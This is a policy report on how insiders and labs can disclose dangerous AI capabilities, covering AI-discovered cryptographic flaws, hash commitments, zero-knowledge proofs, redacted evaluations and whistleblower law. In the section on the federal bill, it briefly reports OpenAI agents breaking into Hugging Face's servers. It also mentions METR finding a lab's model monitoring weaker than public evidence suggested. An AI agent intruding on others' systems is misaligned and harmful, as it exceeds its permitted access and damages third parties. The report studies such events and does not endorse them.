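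Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the methods the NSA had flagged that the secret might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that works on ordinary computers. The stopgap is consistent with this, because RSA of any practical size offers little lasting protection from quantum computers. Soon afterwards the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him one such curve, P-256, was broken. Google and Mozilla announced on 3 December that they would move away from it.

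Valsorda could still be wrong. None of the flagged methods is currently approved for these networks, so the NSA might have wanted them gone anyway. Cryptographers can also call a method "broken" when it is still secure in practice. Schneier (2026), in *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?*, distinguishes a publishable result from one that lets someone read real traffic. The best known attacks on P-256 take about 2¹²⁸ steps. A cryptographer would call it broken if a new attack took 2¹¹⁰, but a machine doing a billion billion steps a second would still need about 41 million years to finish that attack.

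The public evidence by 8 December was uneven:

| Claim | Best public evidence | Still unpublished |
|---|---|---|
| A quantum attack exists on some lattice problems, with no practical use yet | Anthropic's papers and CIRG's assessment | Nothing that affects the main conclusion |
| AI companies found weaknesses in cryptography now in use | Statement by three US agencies | Which algorithms, how the attacks work and what they cost |
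| OpenAI and Anthropic found them | Press reports | Which company found what, and when |
| One weakness affects P-256 | Valsorda's inference and Schneier's unnamed source | Official confirmation, and how badly it is broken |
| A lab has broken RSA-2048 | Rumour only | Any evidence that it is true |

### What the vague warning achieved

The companies best placed to act responded quickly to the warning. But Google had signed the joint statement and may have known more than the public did, so its decision is weak evidence that a vague warning is enough. Mozilla had not signed, though it may also have been briefed privately.

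Most of the plan was also in place already. In June President Trump had ordered agencies to move their most important systems to post-quantum key exchange by 2030 and post-quantum digital signatures by 2031. NSA's *News & Highlights* lists further post-quantum measures on 1 October. About 70% of the browser traffic reaching Cloudflare had post-quantum protection. The agencies were asking people to do sooner what they had agreed to do, which is much easier than persuading them to start.

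The advice was useful without the details because the same remedy worked for almost any weakness in the older methods. A company that replaces both RSA and elliptic curves does not need to know which one has the flaw. The engineer's warning about water plants would sometimes be useful without the details too. Utilities can disconnect their controllers from the internet without knowing how the model gets in, but they cannot repair a particular controller unless somebody tells them what is wrong with it.

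Many of the costs people associate with the warning came earlier. The false claims about RSA had spread for days before the agencies said anything, so they are better evidence against leaks and silence than against official vagueness. But the warning had costs of its own:

- Readers confused the secret findings with Anthropic's papers. Lefkowitz (2026), in *Don’t Panic!*, describes daily headlines about a problem that most of the public did not need to worry about.
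- Bitcoin, which relies on a 256-bit elliptic curve, fell below $50,000 on 4 December amid fears about encryption. Falling technology shares that day may also have contributed.
- Soghoian fears that organisations will now upgrade in a hurry, without the years of planning and testing that preceded the year 2000 computer fixes, and take important systems offline by mistake.

The warning also gave rivals and attackers a hint about where to look. A lab that would have spread its computing power over ten cryptographic methods could now concentrate on one or two. That was more useful than the news that AI had found more attacks, since Anthropic's July papers had already shown that it could find new ones. The agencies could have avoided the hint by flagging every older method equally, but then operators would not have known what to replace first.

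If a rival can find the flaw in a few months, secrecy will not protect systems that have until 2030 to upgrade. Reuters reported on 6 December that the NSA was weighing restrictions on AI research into cryptography, apparently to limit that risk at its source (carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) adds that researchers might need security clearances, that the government might get a "first look" at findings, and that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused such work. The NSA disputed the reports of a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). American rules would not stop a foreign lab that had understood the hint.

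### A statement by vetted experts

CIRG's statement on the lattice papers shows how experts can support a claim that most people cannot check. The experts saw the results early, and their names were public, so a mistake could have damaged their reputations. Anthropic's proofs were in a form that computers can verify, so nobody had to trust the experts on the mathematics. The experts mainly contributed a practical judgement about who needed to worry.

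Suppose a reader gives a claim a 10% chance of being true. If a panel endorses 95% of true claims and 5% of false ones, its endorsement should raise the chance to about 68%. If anonymous posts support 50% of true claims and 30% of false ones, a supporting post should raise it only to about 16%.

An expert statement proves only that the experts saw some evidence and reached a conclusion. They may have had too little time or seen only selected evidence, and an expert who depends on the company for future access has a reason to be polite. The reader also needs to know which question the experts answered, since CIRG's reassurance about lattices, for example, gave no information about P-256.

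By the end of the first week of December, there was no comparable public assessment of the unpublished findings. Soghoian understands that the people who know the details have promised secrecy and could lose access to further information if they speak. He wants cryptographers to be briefed and free to talk. They could not discuss everything, but even a statement such as "ordinary users need do nothing this month" would have carried more weight from CIRG than from the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust because it also breaks codes.

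### A hash commitment

A hash commitment lets someone prove later that they wrote down a particular statement by a certain date, without showing it to anyone in the meantime. It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a fixed-length number. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns "hello" into a number that begins 2cf24dba in hexadecimal notation, and "Hello" into one that begins 185f8db3. Computing the number is easy, but the only known way to recover the text from it is to guess.

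The engineer could use one as follows:

1. Write the statement: "On 3 March the model broke into 14 of 20 replica water plants."
2. Have a computer generate a long random number, called a salt, and keep it secret.
3. Join the salt to the statement and compute the hash of the two together.
4. Publish the hash somewhere that records the date.
5. Later, reveal the statement and the salt. Anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches.

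The match proves that the engineer had settled on the exact wording by the date of publication. Changing 14 to 15 afterwards would give a different hash, and no existing computer could find another statement and salt that produce the same hash.

The salt is essential because, without it, an outsider who suspected the general subject could try every combination of 21 possible results, 365 dates and 50 phrasings of the sentence. That makes 383,250 guesses, which a laptop could check in about a second. A 256-bit salt multiplies the number of guesses by about 10⁷⁷.

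Charles Hoskinson, who had been briefed on Anthropic's main lattice paper, posted a hash of its title on 29 November to show that he knew it, but he left out the salt. By 7:10 the next morning, Michael DeBono had recovered the title by using two AI models, Gemini and Fable, to guess plausible wordings. The title's many technical terms made it easier to guess, because only so many of them belong together. Aaronson could tell from the title roughly what the attack did and which standards it concerned, but not how it worked. The harm was small because Anthropic published the paper that evening. If Hoskinson had instead hashed the name of a flawed algorithm, people could have guessed it without AI.

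Even a perfect commitment does not prove that the statement is true, since the engineer could commit to an invented test result. Someone could also publish 21 hashes, one for each possible result, and later reveal the statement behind only the correct one. Until the engineer reveals the statement, the hash gives the utilities no reason to act. It is still useful as a record, because if the company later claimed that nobody had known of the problem in March, the engineer could show that somebody had.

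### A zero-knowledge proof

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. In a standard example, a friend tells a colour-blind woman that two balls, which look identical to her, are different colours. She hides them behind her back, decides at random whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, the friend could only guess and would be right half the time, so the chance of 20 correct answers in a row would be less than one in a million. After 20 correct answers, the woman has good reason to believe that the colours differ, but she still does not know which ball is which colour.

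Computers can do something similar for calculations. The prover shows that a secret file makes a known program produce a certain result. In many modern versions, a hash function supplies the random challenges, so the prover can publish a single proof that anyone can check.

In March 2026, Google Quantum AI reported that its researchers had designed more efficient quantum circuits for attacking the 256-bit elliptic curve that protects Bitcoin. They estimated that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, could run the circuits in minutes. They published the estimate but kept the circuits secret, and supplied a zero-knowledge proof that they had circuits of the size they described. Other researchers could therefore take the result seriously without receiving instructions for the attack.

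The proof covered only the circuits. The figure of 500,000 also depends on assumptions about hardware that nobody has built, and no calculation can prove those assumptions. A commenter on Aaronson's *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools* similarly objected that two of that spring's new estimates for quantum attacks demonstrated no new experimental ability.

A zero-knowledge proof could support only part of the engineer's warning. If the model had produced a file that opens a valve in a simulated plant, the engineer could prove that such a file exists without releasing it. But the proof would not show that the model wrote the file without help, or that real plants use the same settings. The engineer would also have to publish an exact description of the simulated plant, which could direct attackers to a particular controller.

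A proof also removes doubt for everyone who reads it. A rival that might have dismissed the engineer's word as a rumour would know that the attack was possible. That certainty may be the most useful part of the disclosure for a lab deciding whether to fund a similar project.

### METR's redacted assessment

Most claims about AI labs are too imprecise to prove mathematically. In November 2026, METR tried to measure how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. With access to internal data, it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence could accelerate other developers.

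Readers could still learn the main estimate after the redactions, along with who had made it and that METR had seen more than they had. The conclusion was also awkward for Anthropic, because METR said separately that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. An uncomfortable finding that survives a company's redactions deserves more trust than a flattering one, since the company has no reason to want it published. Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had reached its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress, though it based this on what it expected from future models.

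Readers could not check how METR got from the evidence to the estimate. This mattered more because much of the evidence was ambiguous. Another expert with the same data might have concluded that the speed-up was much smaller, or that it came mostly from more computing power. The hidden evidence could also have contained a mistake like the one about the botulinum toxin.

A reviewer can partly make up for this by telling readers which way the hidden evidence points. METR had done so in October, when it reviewed another part of Anthropic's August risk report. It wrote that examples missing from the public version had led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This warned readers against being too optimistic without revealing the examples.

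Rivals could also learn from the redacted version that AI assistance seemed to be producing results at a leading lab, which might help a research director argue for more of it. The missing evidence would presumably have shown them where it was most useful. But other frontier labs were already using AI heavily in their research, so the conclusion alone probably changed few plans.

### Who should decide what to remove

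A company knows best what would help its competitors, but it can also use the risk of helping them as an excuse to hide something embarrassing. After Hiroshima, the army similarly used secrecy to suppress Szilard's petition.

Evaluators know which evidence supports their conclusions but may not realise that a harmless-looking chart would save a rival months of work. Their reputation depends on publishing convincing reports, and their next assignment may depend on the company's goodwill.

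A government agency would have more authority than either, but it may want the capability for itself. The American government has a process for deciding whether to disclose the software flaws it knows about or keep them for spying, and Soghoian thinks the process leans towards secrecy. He would rather have NIST speak for the government on encryption than the NSA.

A reasonable arrangement would let the company propose redactions and the evaluator object to them. A small panel with no stake in the company would settle disputes. Biologists already do something like this when an expert committee decides who may see sensitive protein data. It would be harder for AI, because many of the people who could judge whether a detail helps the company's rivals are employed by those rivals, or hope to be. The panel would also need to decide quickly, since a report on a lab's research can be out of date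 within months.

Whoever decides what to remove, the evaluator should be free to publish its conclusion, give a general reason for each removal and say whether the hidden evidence makes the risk look lower or higher. Sometimes even the reason would reveal too much, as with some of Anthropic's redactions, or draw attention to the gap, as the cut in the Smyth Report may have done. In those cases the evaluator could give one reason for a group of removals.

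METR could also use hash commitments, publishing a separate salted hash for each passage it removes. As passages stopped being sensitive, it could release them one at a time, and readers could check that nobody had edited them since the hashes were published.

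## Who can be told instead of the public, and what does the law protect?

An insider can often get a response by telling a few people who have the power to act. Most of them need to know only that a capability exists and how strong it is. US law protects only some employees, and mainly when they warn the company or the government. European law also protects some warnings to the public.

### What each recipient needs to know

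The engineer whose company has a model that breaks into water plants could go to six kinds of recipient, listed here from smallest reach to largest.

| Recipient | What they need in order to act | Who else may learn of it | How it could leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers and board | Existence and extent; they can look up the method themselves | Company lawyers, security staff and perhaps the people the report criticises | Internal messages, departing staff |
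| Outside auditor or evaluator | Extent, and enough of the method to repeat the test | The auditor's colleagues, and usually the company | Weaker computer security, or a published report that gives too much away |
| Regulator | Existence, extent and what is at risk, such as the type of controller | Other agencies, elected officials, sometimes allied governments | Hacking, public records requests, a careless briefing |
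| Legislators | Existence and rough extent | Aides, party colleagues, witnesses | A hearing, or a politician who wants publicity |
| Journalists | Existence and extent, with proof | Editors, lawyers, other sources, and the company when they ask it for comment | Hacked or seized notes, then the story itself |
| Public | Existence, and what people should do about it | Everyone, including rivals and attackers | It is already out |

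None of these recipients needs the attack program. The makers of the control systems might, because they have to fix the flaws it uses.

The board can stop a release the same day, and telling its members keeps the information inside the company, but they may have the strongest reasons to go ahead. An auditor can check an insider's claim and make it more credible, but usually cannot order anyone to act.

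A regulator may be able to give orders, but its staff may not know which details matter and so may ask for all of them. An engineer could tell them which document to demand, such as the test report of 3 March, instead of describing its contents. Anyone who stole that message would learn very little.

Legislators are harder to hold to a promise of secrecy. The US Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution and lawsuits over what they say in their legislative work. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel relied on this protection when he read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee hearing.

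Reporters usually need more evidence than they print, so an insider might have to show a newspaper material it won't publish. But a public warning can work with almost no detail. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* relays a Semafor report that three senators were working on a bipartisan AI safety bill, motivated largely by Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. The report appeared two days after Coxon's non-technical posts.

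### California's SB 53

The American law that comes closest to the engineer's situation is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish them for giving information to any of the following, or use a contract to prevent it:

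- California's attorney general
- a federal authority
- someone with authority over them at work
- another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem.

The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the transparency rules in the same law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

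The law probably covers the engineer because they test models. A model that attacks water plants by itself fits the second category, but the number of victims is harder to establish. Poisoning a city's water could injure far more than 50 people, while shutting down one plant for a day might injure nobody.

Many other insiders get less protection. According to a California Legislature analysis, changes to the bill removed contractors from its whistleblower protections, so those protections don't cover an outside evaluator working inside a lab. They may not cover a researcher who trains models and hears about the test from a colleague either. That researcher can still use California's general whistleblower law, but it protects reports of broken laws, and a danger may not break any. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticises late amendments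 for narrowing who qualifies and weakening the safeguards. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) is also partly disappointed but welcomes the protection for internal reports and the requirement to tell employees their rights.

SB 53 sets no limit on how technical a protected report may be. The attorney general may forward the report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Officials must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security before forwarding it. The public cannot obtain it through a records request, but an engineer whose report included the training method could not control how many offices received it.

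The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. They must send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it and share the reports with directors and officers every quarter, except with any director or officer a report accuses. An employee who sues over retaliation needs to show only that the report contributed to it. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report.

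The list of recipients does not include journalists, the public or outside safety organisations. Disclosure to an outside safety organisation was at issue when OpenAI dismissed three researchers in October.

Congress could also override SB 53. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House proposal from June that would override state AI laws for three years. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that a Senate draft would also override them. Neither draft had become law by early December. If a federal law displaced SB 53 without replacing its whistleblower rules, the engineer would lose the protection described here.

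### When an employee may disclose a trade secret

A training method is usually a trade secret, so an employee who reveals one risks a lawsuit and sometimes prosecution. Section 1833(b) of Title 18 of the US Code, which Congress passed in 2016, gives people immunity under federal and state trade secret law when they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. They may also include the secret in a court filing made under seal. Unlike SB 53's protections, this immunity covers contractors and consultants.

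The immunity allows an insider to disclose even a method, but only to people with a duty or a promise to keep it confidential. The main obstacle is that the disclosure must report a suspected "violation of law", and building a model that can break into water plants is not in itself illegal. SB 53, however, requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. If a company's framework promised an assessment before wide internal use and managers skipped it, the insider could report a suspected violation. The immunity clearly applies only in this second case, although the danger is the same in both.

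The immunity does not excuse breaking into files the employee had no right to open, and its text refers only to trade secret law, so a company might still sue for breach of a confidentiality agreement. It also may not prevent a lawsuit from starting. In 2016 a federal judge in Massachusetts let the insurer Unum proceed with its suit against an employee who had given company documents to his lawyer. The judge wanted evidence of what the documents contained and how the employee meant to use them before deciding whether the immunity applied.

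### When European law protects going public

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of certain EU laws that they learn about through their work. It covers employees, former staff and self-employed contractors. Since 2 August 2026 it has also applied to breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The European AI Office, which supervises the most capable general-purpose models, opened an encrypted channel for anonymous reports in November 2025.

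Someone who reasonably believes that their information is true may report it inside the company or go straight to the authorities. They may go public in three situations:

1. They have reported to an authority, with or without telling the company first, and nobody has taken appropriate action in time. An authority normally has three months to respond, or six in justified cases.
2. They reasonably believe that the breach may be an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, for example because it could do irreversible damage.
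3. They reasonably believe that reporting to an authority would lead to retaliation or is unlikely to work, for example because the authority is colluding with the company.

The directive also limits what whistleblowers may reveal. It overrides confidentiality agreements and trade secret law only if they reasonably believed that disclosing the information was necessary to reveal the breach. An engineer in Dublin might need to publish the fact that the company skipped a safety assessment, and perhaps the result that made the assessment urgent, but probably not the training method.

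These rules still cover a danger only if it involves a breach. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so neglecting a danger may often be a breach. But the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so lawyers could dispute whether the engineer's report about an unreleased model concerns a breach. The directive also works through the national laws of EU countries, and an engineer in San Francisco would probably struggle to use it against a Californian employer.

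### The federal bill and the gap it leaves

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect AI workers who tell their employer, regulators, law enforcement or Congress about a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, call it the strongest proposal so far. They point out that it has no equivalent of SB 53's threshold of 50 victims or $1 billion in damage, and that federal whistleblower law has used the "substantial and specific" test for decades.

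OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. It is unclear whether any law would have protected an employee who had foreseen the danger and warned a government agency. The federal law that covers warnings about danger applies only to government employees. Most state laws protect only reports of illegal conduct, though New York's is an exception.

In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, with contractors included. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) was still a bill on 8 December, so the amendment did not yet protect anyone. Grassley will have to reintroduce his own bill if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January.

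| Rule | What an insider may disclose | To whom | Protects telling the press or public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A catastrophic danger or a breach of the same law | The company, California's attorney general, federal authorities | No |
| Section 1833(b) | Trade secrets, to report a suspected violation of law | Officials and lawyers in confidence; courts under seal | No |
| EU directive | Breaches of certain EU laws, including the AI Act | The company and the authorities | Yes, in three situations |
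| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not yet law) | A substantial and specific danger, or a violation of law | The company, regulators, law enforcement, Congress | No |

An American engineer who told a newspaper about the model would have no protection under any of these rules. The constitutional right to free speech restrains the government, not a private employer. The company could dismiss the engineer, sue for breach of confidentiality and, if the story revealed a method, sue over trade secrets. Grassley's bill would not change this if it passed.

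### How the Right to Warn letter ordered the routes

The signatories of the 2024 Right to Warn letter wanted companies to fill this gap by making promises. One signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise OpenAI. Sayidali and colleagues report that his refusal put nearly $2 million of his shares at risk. OpenAI backed down after media coverage.

The signatories asked companies for four commitments. Companies would:

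1. stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and stop threatening people's shares to enforce them
2. set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
3. let staff raise concerns with any of these, or with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets
4. not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

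The letter's signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous process for restricted disclosure existed, people should use it before going public. Until then, they wanted to stay free to go to the public.

The letter treats criticism and confidential information differently. An employee could say publicly at any time that the company was taking unacceptable risks, as long as they revealed no trade secrets, but could publish confidential information about those risks only as a last resort. The fourth commitment does not explicitly exclude trade secrets, so the letter does not settle whether the engineer could publish the training method if the method itself made the model dangerous and the company and the regulator had both ignored the engineer.

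An employee who distrusts both the company and the government might prefer to tell the independent organisation, but SB 53 covers only disclosures to the other two. The independent organisation would also be the hardest option to set up, because somebody has to choose it, pay for it and secure its computers.

### What intelligence staff may do

American intelligence agencies face a similar problem, often with far more sensitive information. They restrict who may hear a concern so that the person raising it can describe it in full.

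A 1998 law lets an employee or contractor take an "urgent concern" that involves classified information to an inspector general, an official who investigates an agency from within but has some legal independence from its head. The inspector general normally has 14 days to decide whether the complaint is credible. If it is, the head of the agency has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees of Congress. If the inspector general rejects the complaint or passes it on inaccurately, the employee may contact the committees directly, but has to notify the agency head and follow instructions for contacting them securely. Other laws forbid retaliation against staff who use these routes. Those protections don't cover staff who give the same information to a journalist, which can be a crime.

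A 2019 complaint showed how officials can block this route and how hard it is to keep it blocked. An intelligence officer alleged that President Trump had pressed Ukraine to interfere in the next American election. The inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent on 26 August, but the acting director of national intelligence withheld it from Congress on legal advice from the Justice Department. On 9 September the inspector general told the committees that the complaint existed, without revealing its contents. That was enough for them to demand it, and they received it on 25 September, about three weeks late.

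People at AI labs have nobody quite like an inspector general to report to. A company's head of safety works for the executives a complaint might embarrass, and could lose their job for displeasing them. The congressional intelligence committees have secure rooms and staff with security clearances, but an ordinary committee might keep a lab's training method in an office email account. Congress could give AI workers access to similar rooms and staff without classifying what the workers know.

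Lab employees are only partly comparable to intelligence officers, who have agreed to keep government secrets and can be prosecuted for revealing them. A lab's secrets belong to a company, which may want to hide them for commercial reasons. Making it a crime to reveal them to the press would give companies a power that governments normally reserve for national security.

### A clearing-house for dangerous capabilities

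*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* proposes one government office to receive warnings about AI and pass them to the people who can respond. O'Brien and colleagues developed the plan through interviews with 66 experts. It would work as follows:

1. A finder, such as a lab, an outside evaluator or a whistleblower, reports a dangerous capability to the office, which they call the coordinator.
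2. The coordinator checks that the report is credible and decides how urgent it is.
3. It sends the report to a working group for that type of danger. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, would lead the group for hacking, and the health department the one for biological weapons.
4. The group tests the claim and organises a response with the lab and others, such as water utilities or DNA suppliers.
5. In the most serious cases, the coordinator or the group alerts the president and the National Security Council.

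The reports would contain test results, the precautions the lab has taken, and how much computing power it used to train the model. They would leave out the model's architecture, its training data, and the techniques for training and fine-tuning it. The office would learn that a capability exists and how extensive it is, but it could not leak the methods behind it because it would not collect them. Details of the chips and training time would still help a competitor estimate the cost of catching up, and the location of the computers could interest a thief.

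One of the plan's two scenarios closely resembles the engineer's. Partway through training, a lab finds that its model can break into critical infrastructure. The coordinator tells CISA, which confirms the result, and the lab tightens its security. Agencies then use the model to find flaws across several industries and get them fixed. A year later a hostile country builds a similar model, attacks, and does little damage.

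That one-year estimate is probably optimistic, because open-weight models now trail the best closed models on cyber skills by only about half a year. Operators of industrial equipment could need most of that time just to schedule repairs.

In the biological scenario, academic researchers discover that a design tool can produce viable viruses. If the developer failed to report the finding, the researchers could report it to the coordinator themselves. This matters for insiders because a system that accepted reports only from companies would miss the warnings that companies wanted to hide. O'Brien and colleagues want staff with AI expertise to handle whistleblowers' reports, since existing government hotlines do not have such staff by default.

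The weakest part of the design may be the number of bodies that could receive a report. The suggested biological group has 12 members, including offices in the health, homeland security, defence, commerce and state departments, and up to five more bodies could join. The plan counts the coordinator's ability to send a report to everyone at once as an advantage. If each of 17 bodies had an independent 2% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be about 29%. Sending the full report to three of them and a one-line summary to the rest would cut the risk of the full report leaking to about 6%. O'Brien and colleagues do suggest keeping some details within the coordinator's office or the lead agency.

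The plan would cost about $8 million a year for 15 staff to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports. It relied partly on a reporting requirement in a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The encryption warning of December 2026 followed a roughly similar path, from AI companies to government agencies and then to the operators of vulnerable systems.

### Reporting in person, within agreed limits

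A clearing-house helps only if insiders can reach it without their employer finding out. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider an extreme version of this problem, in which a government may be watching its own AI workers to hide that it is breaking a treaty. Encrypted messages are not enough if someone has tampered with the worker's computer or put a camera above the desk, so they propose face-to-face meetings:

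1. The inspectors and the developer agree on what staff may discuss. Staff may describe a possible violation in general terms and suggest where to investigate, but they may not hand over models, data or code.
2. The developer regularly sends relevant employees to a nearby building that the inspectors control. Everyone goes, whether or not they have anything to report, and every visit lasts the same time.
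3. Each employee reads what the developer has officially declared about their work. They use a computer that both sides supervise, but neither side can see the screen.
4. The inspectors take only a hash of the declaration, to check that it matches the one they received elsewhere.
5. The employee tells the inspectors in private whether the declaration is true.

The agreement also limits what the inspectors may ask. If they press for trade secrets, employees can report this to the developer, so each side has a way to detect the other breaking the agreement.

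Very little information needs to leave the company. Ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish 1,024 situations, which is enough to show an inspector where to look but far too little to describe how to train a model. The routine visits also hide who spoke. If 40 employees go each month and one reports a violation, the developer has a one in 40 chance of guessing who it was from the visits alone. But the content of the report can narrow the list a lot. If only three people saw the water plant test, a question about it would point to those three.

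The developer could also leave the best-informed people off the list, or send impostors. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors compare the list with scientific publications and social media, and check whether visitors know what someone in their job should know. They also consider financial rewards. America's financial regulator pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines their information helps to produce. Paying only for allegations that investigators can confirm would discourage false ones. None of this would work well if very few people knew about the violation and all of them were loyal. The method needs no new technology, which is an advantage.

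Baker and colleagues designed this for international agreements, but a national regulator could adapt it. Employees would first need something definite to check. For example, a lab could declare every three months the most dangerous capabilities it had found in its internal models. The engineer would then only have to tell the regulator that the declaration left out a cyber capability. SB 53 could serve as a starting point, since it already requires large developers to send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to the state, normally every three months.

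### Buried warnings and the last resort

A restricted warning can fail without anyone outside noticing. Unlike a front-page story, a confidential memo can be ignored without explanation. The recipient may be too busy, may not believe it, or may have other priorities, as Western governments did when Soviet defectors told them about biological weapons.

The recipient may also want the capability. In the clearing-house's cyber scenario, government agencies use the dangerous model to find flaws in American infrastructure. Those agencies, or others they work with, could also use it to find flaws in another country's. SB 53 gives the least protection to an employee who thinks the government is the danger, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government. The law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and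 a federal body.

Defenders of restricted disclosure can argue that it need not replace going public. Under both the Right to Warn proposals and the EU directive, insiders could still publish if other routes fail. That possibility also gives officials a reason to act, much as a disclosure deadline does for a software company.

This reply is persuasive only if the engineer can go public soon enough. Under the European rules, an engineer who goes first to the company and then to an authority could wait three months for the company and another three or six for the authority. Rivals could have the capability by then. The engineer can save three months by going straight to the authority, or go public at once if the danger is imminent. But a court might decide years later that the danger was not imminent enough.

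The engineer also has to know whether the warning has failed. A regulator might be quietly helping utilities replace their controllers, and a newspaper story would alert attackers halfway through the work. The EU directive requires authorities to tell whistleblowers what they have done with a report, although they can leave out sensitive details. SB 53 requires large developers to do this, but not the attorney general. A short confidential message, such as "we have confirmed the problem and the utilities will finish by May", could prevent a harmful disclosure with almost no downside.

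If the regulator doesn't answer, the engineer could still publish much less than they told it, saying only that they reported a serious danger to infrastructure on a particular date and have heard nothing since. That would let legislators and journalists press the regulator, as the inspector general's notice did in 2019, without telling an attacker which equipment to look at.

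## How should an insider weigh the warning against the spread it may cause?

An insider can estimate how much harm each possible disclosure would prevent and how much it would cause by helping rivals and attackers. With plausible numbers, it is worth telling the public that a capability exists or telling a regulator the details, but usually not worth publishing the method. These estimates can easily be wrong, and a harmful disclosure becomes more likely when several people know the same secret and each decides alone.

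### A rule for comparing disclosures

A simple rule is:

value = aB − sC − mL

- a is the added chance of a useful response, and B is the harm that the response would avert
- s is the number of months rivals gain, and C is the harm done by each month
- m is the added chance that somebody misuses the capability, and L is the harm that the misuse would do.

The insider measures a, s and m against what would become known anyway. If the engineer's company plans to announce its model next month, a warning today gives the water utilities one extra month and saves rivals at most one month.

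The numbers below are invented. They set B at 100, C at 4 and L at 200, in any unit of harm.

| Disclosure | a | s | m | aB − sC − mL | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence, to the public | 0.15 | 1 | 0.005 | 15 − 4 − 1 | +10 |
| Full detail, to a regulator | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.001 | 10 − 1 − 0.2 | +8.8 |
| Method, to the public | 0.18 | 5 | 0.03 | 18 − 20 − 6 | −8 |
| Method, to the public, when rivals are only a month behind | 0.18 | 1 | 0.03 | 18 − 4 − 6 | +8 |

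The top two options are too close to rank. If the regulator's chance of responding rises from 10% to 12%, telling the regulator is worth 10.8 and becomes the better choice. Nobody can estimate such a chance to within two percentage points, so the engineer would have to decide on other grounds. For example, a mistaken newspaper story is much harder to correct than a mistaken report to a regulator, who can quietly drop it.

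The case against publishing the method is stronger. Publishing it adds 21 units of harm compared with revealing only that the capability exists, but raises the chance of a response by just three percentage points, because utilities can do little with a training recipe. When rivals are only a month behind, publishing the method does more good than harm, but revealing only that the capability exists is still better. The engineer should therefore consider whether each detail would add more to the response than to the harm.

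The ranking also depends on how bad misuse could be. If the model helped people make pathogens and L were 2,000, telling the public that the capability exists would be worth +1, while telling the regulator would be worth +7. With the other numbers unchanged, telling the regulator becomes the better choice once L passes 500.

The engineer could also tell the regulator everything, then reveal the capability's existence to the public only if the regulator does nothing. If the two warnings succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.15, or 23.5%. The expected harm is 1.2 from telling the regulator plus 90% of the 5 from telling the public, or 5.7 in total, so the plan is worth 17.8. Waiting could reduce the public warning's chance of working. If it halved that chance, the plan would be worth about 11, hardly better than going public at once.

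### What is hard to estimate

The engineer has to guess what others would have found out anyway, and people err in both directions. General Groves greatly overestimated how long the Soviets would need to build a bomb. Experts can also wrongly assume that everyone knows what they know. *We summarized the top info hazard articles* calls this the "typical mind fallacy" and warns against relying on that assumption to judge whether dangerous information is already widespread.

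An insider may also reason that a colleague will probably leak the information if they don't. Suppose there is a 60% chance that someone else will publish the same method tomorrow. The engineer's own leak then makes a difference only in the other 40% of cases, so its expected value changes from −8 to −3.2, which is still a net harm.

C is also uncertain and might even be negative, because *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds that rivals may compete less when they learn they are far apart.

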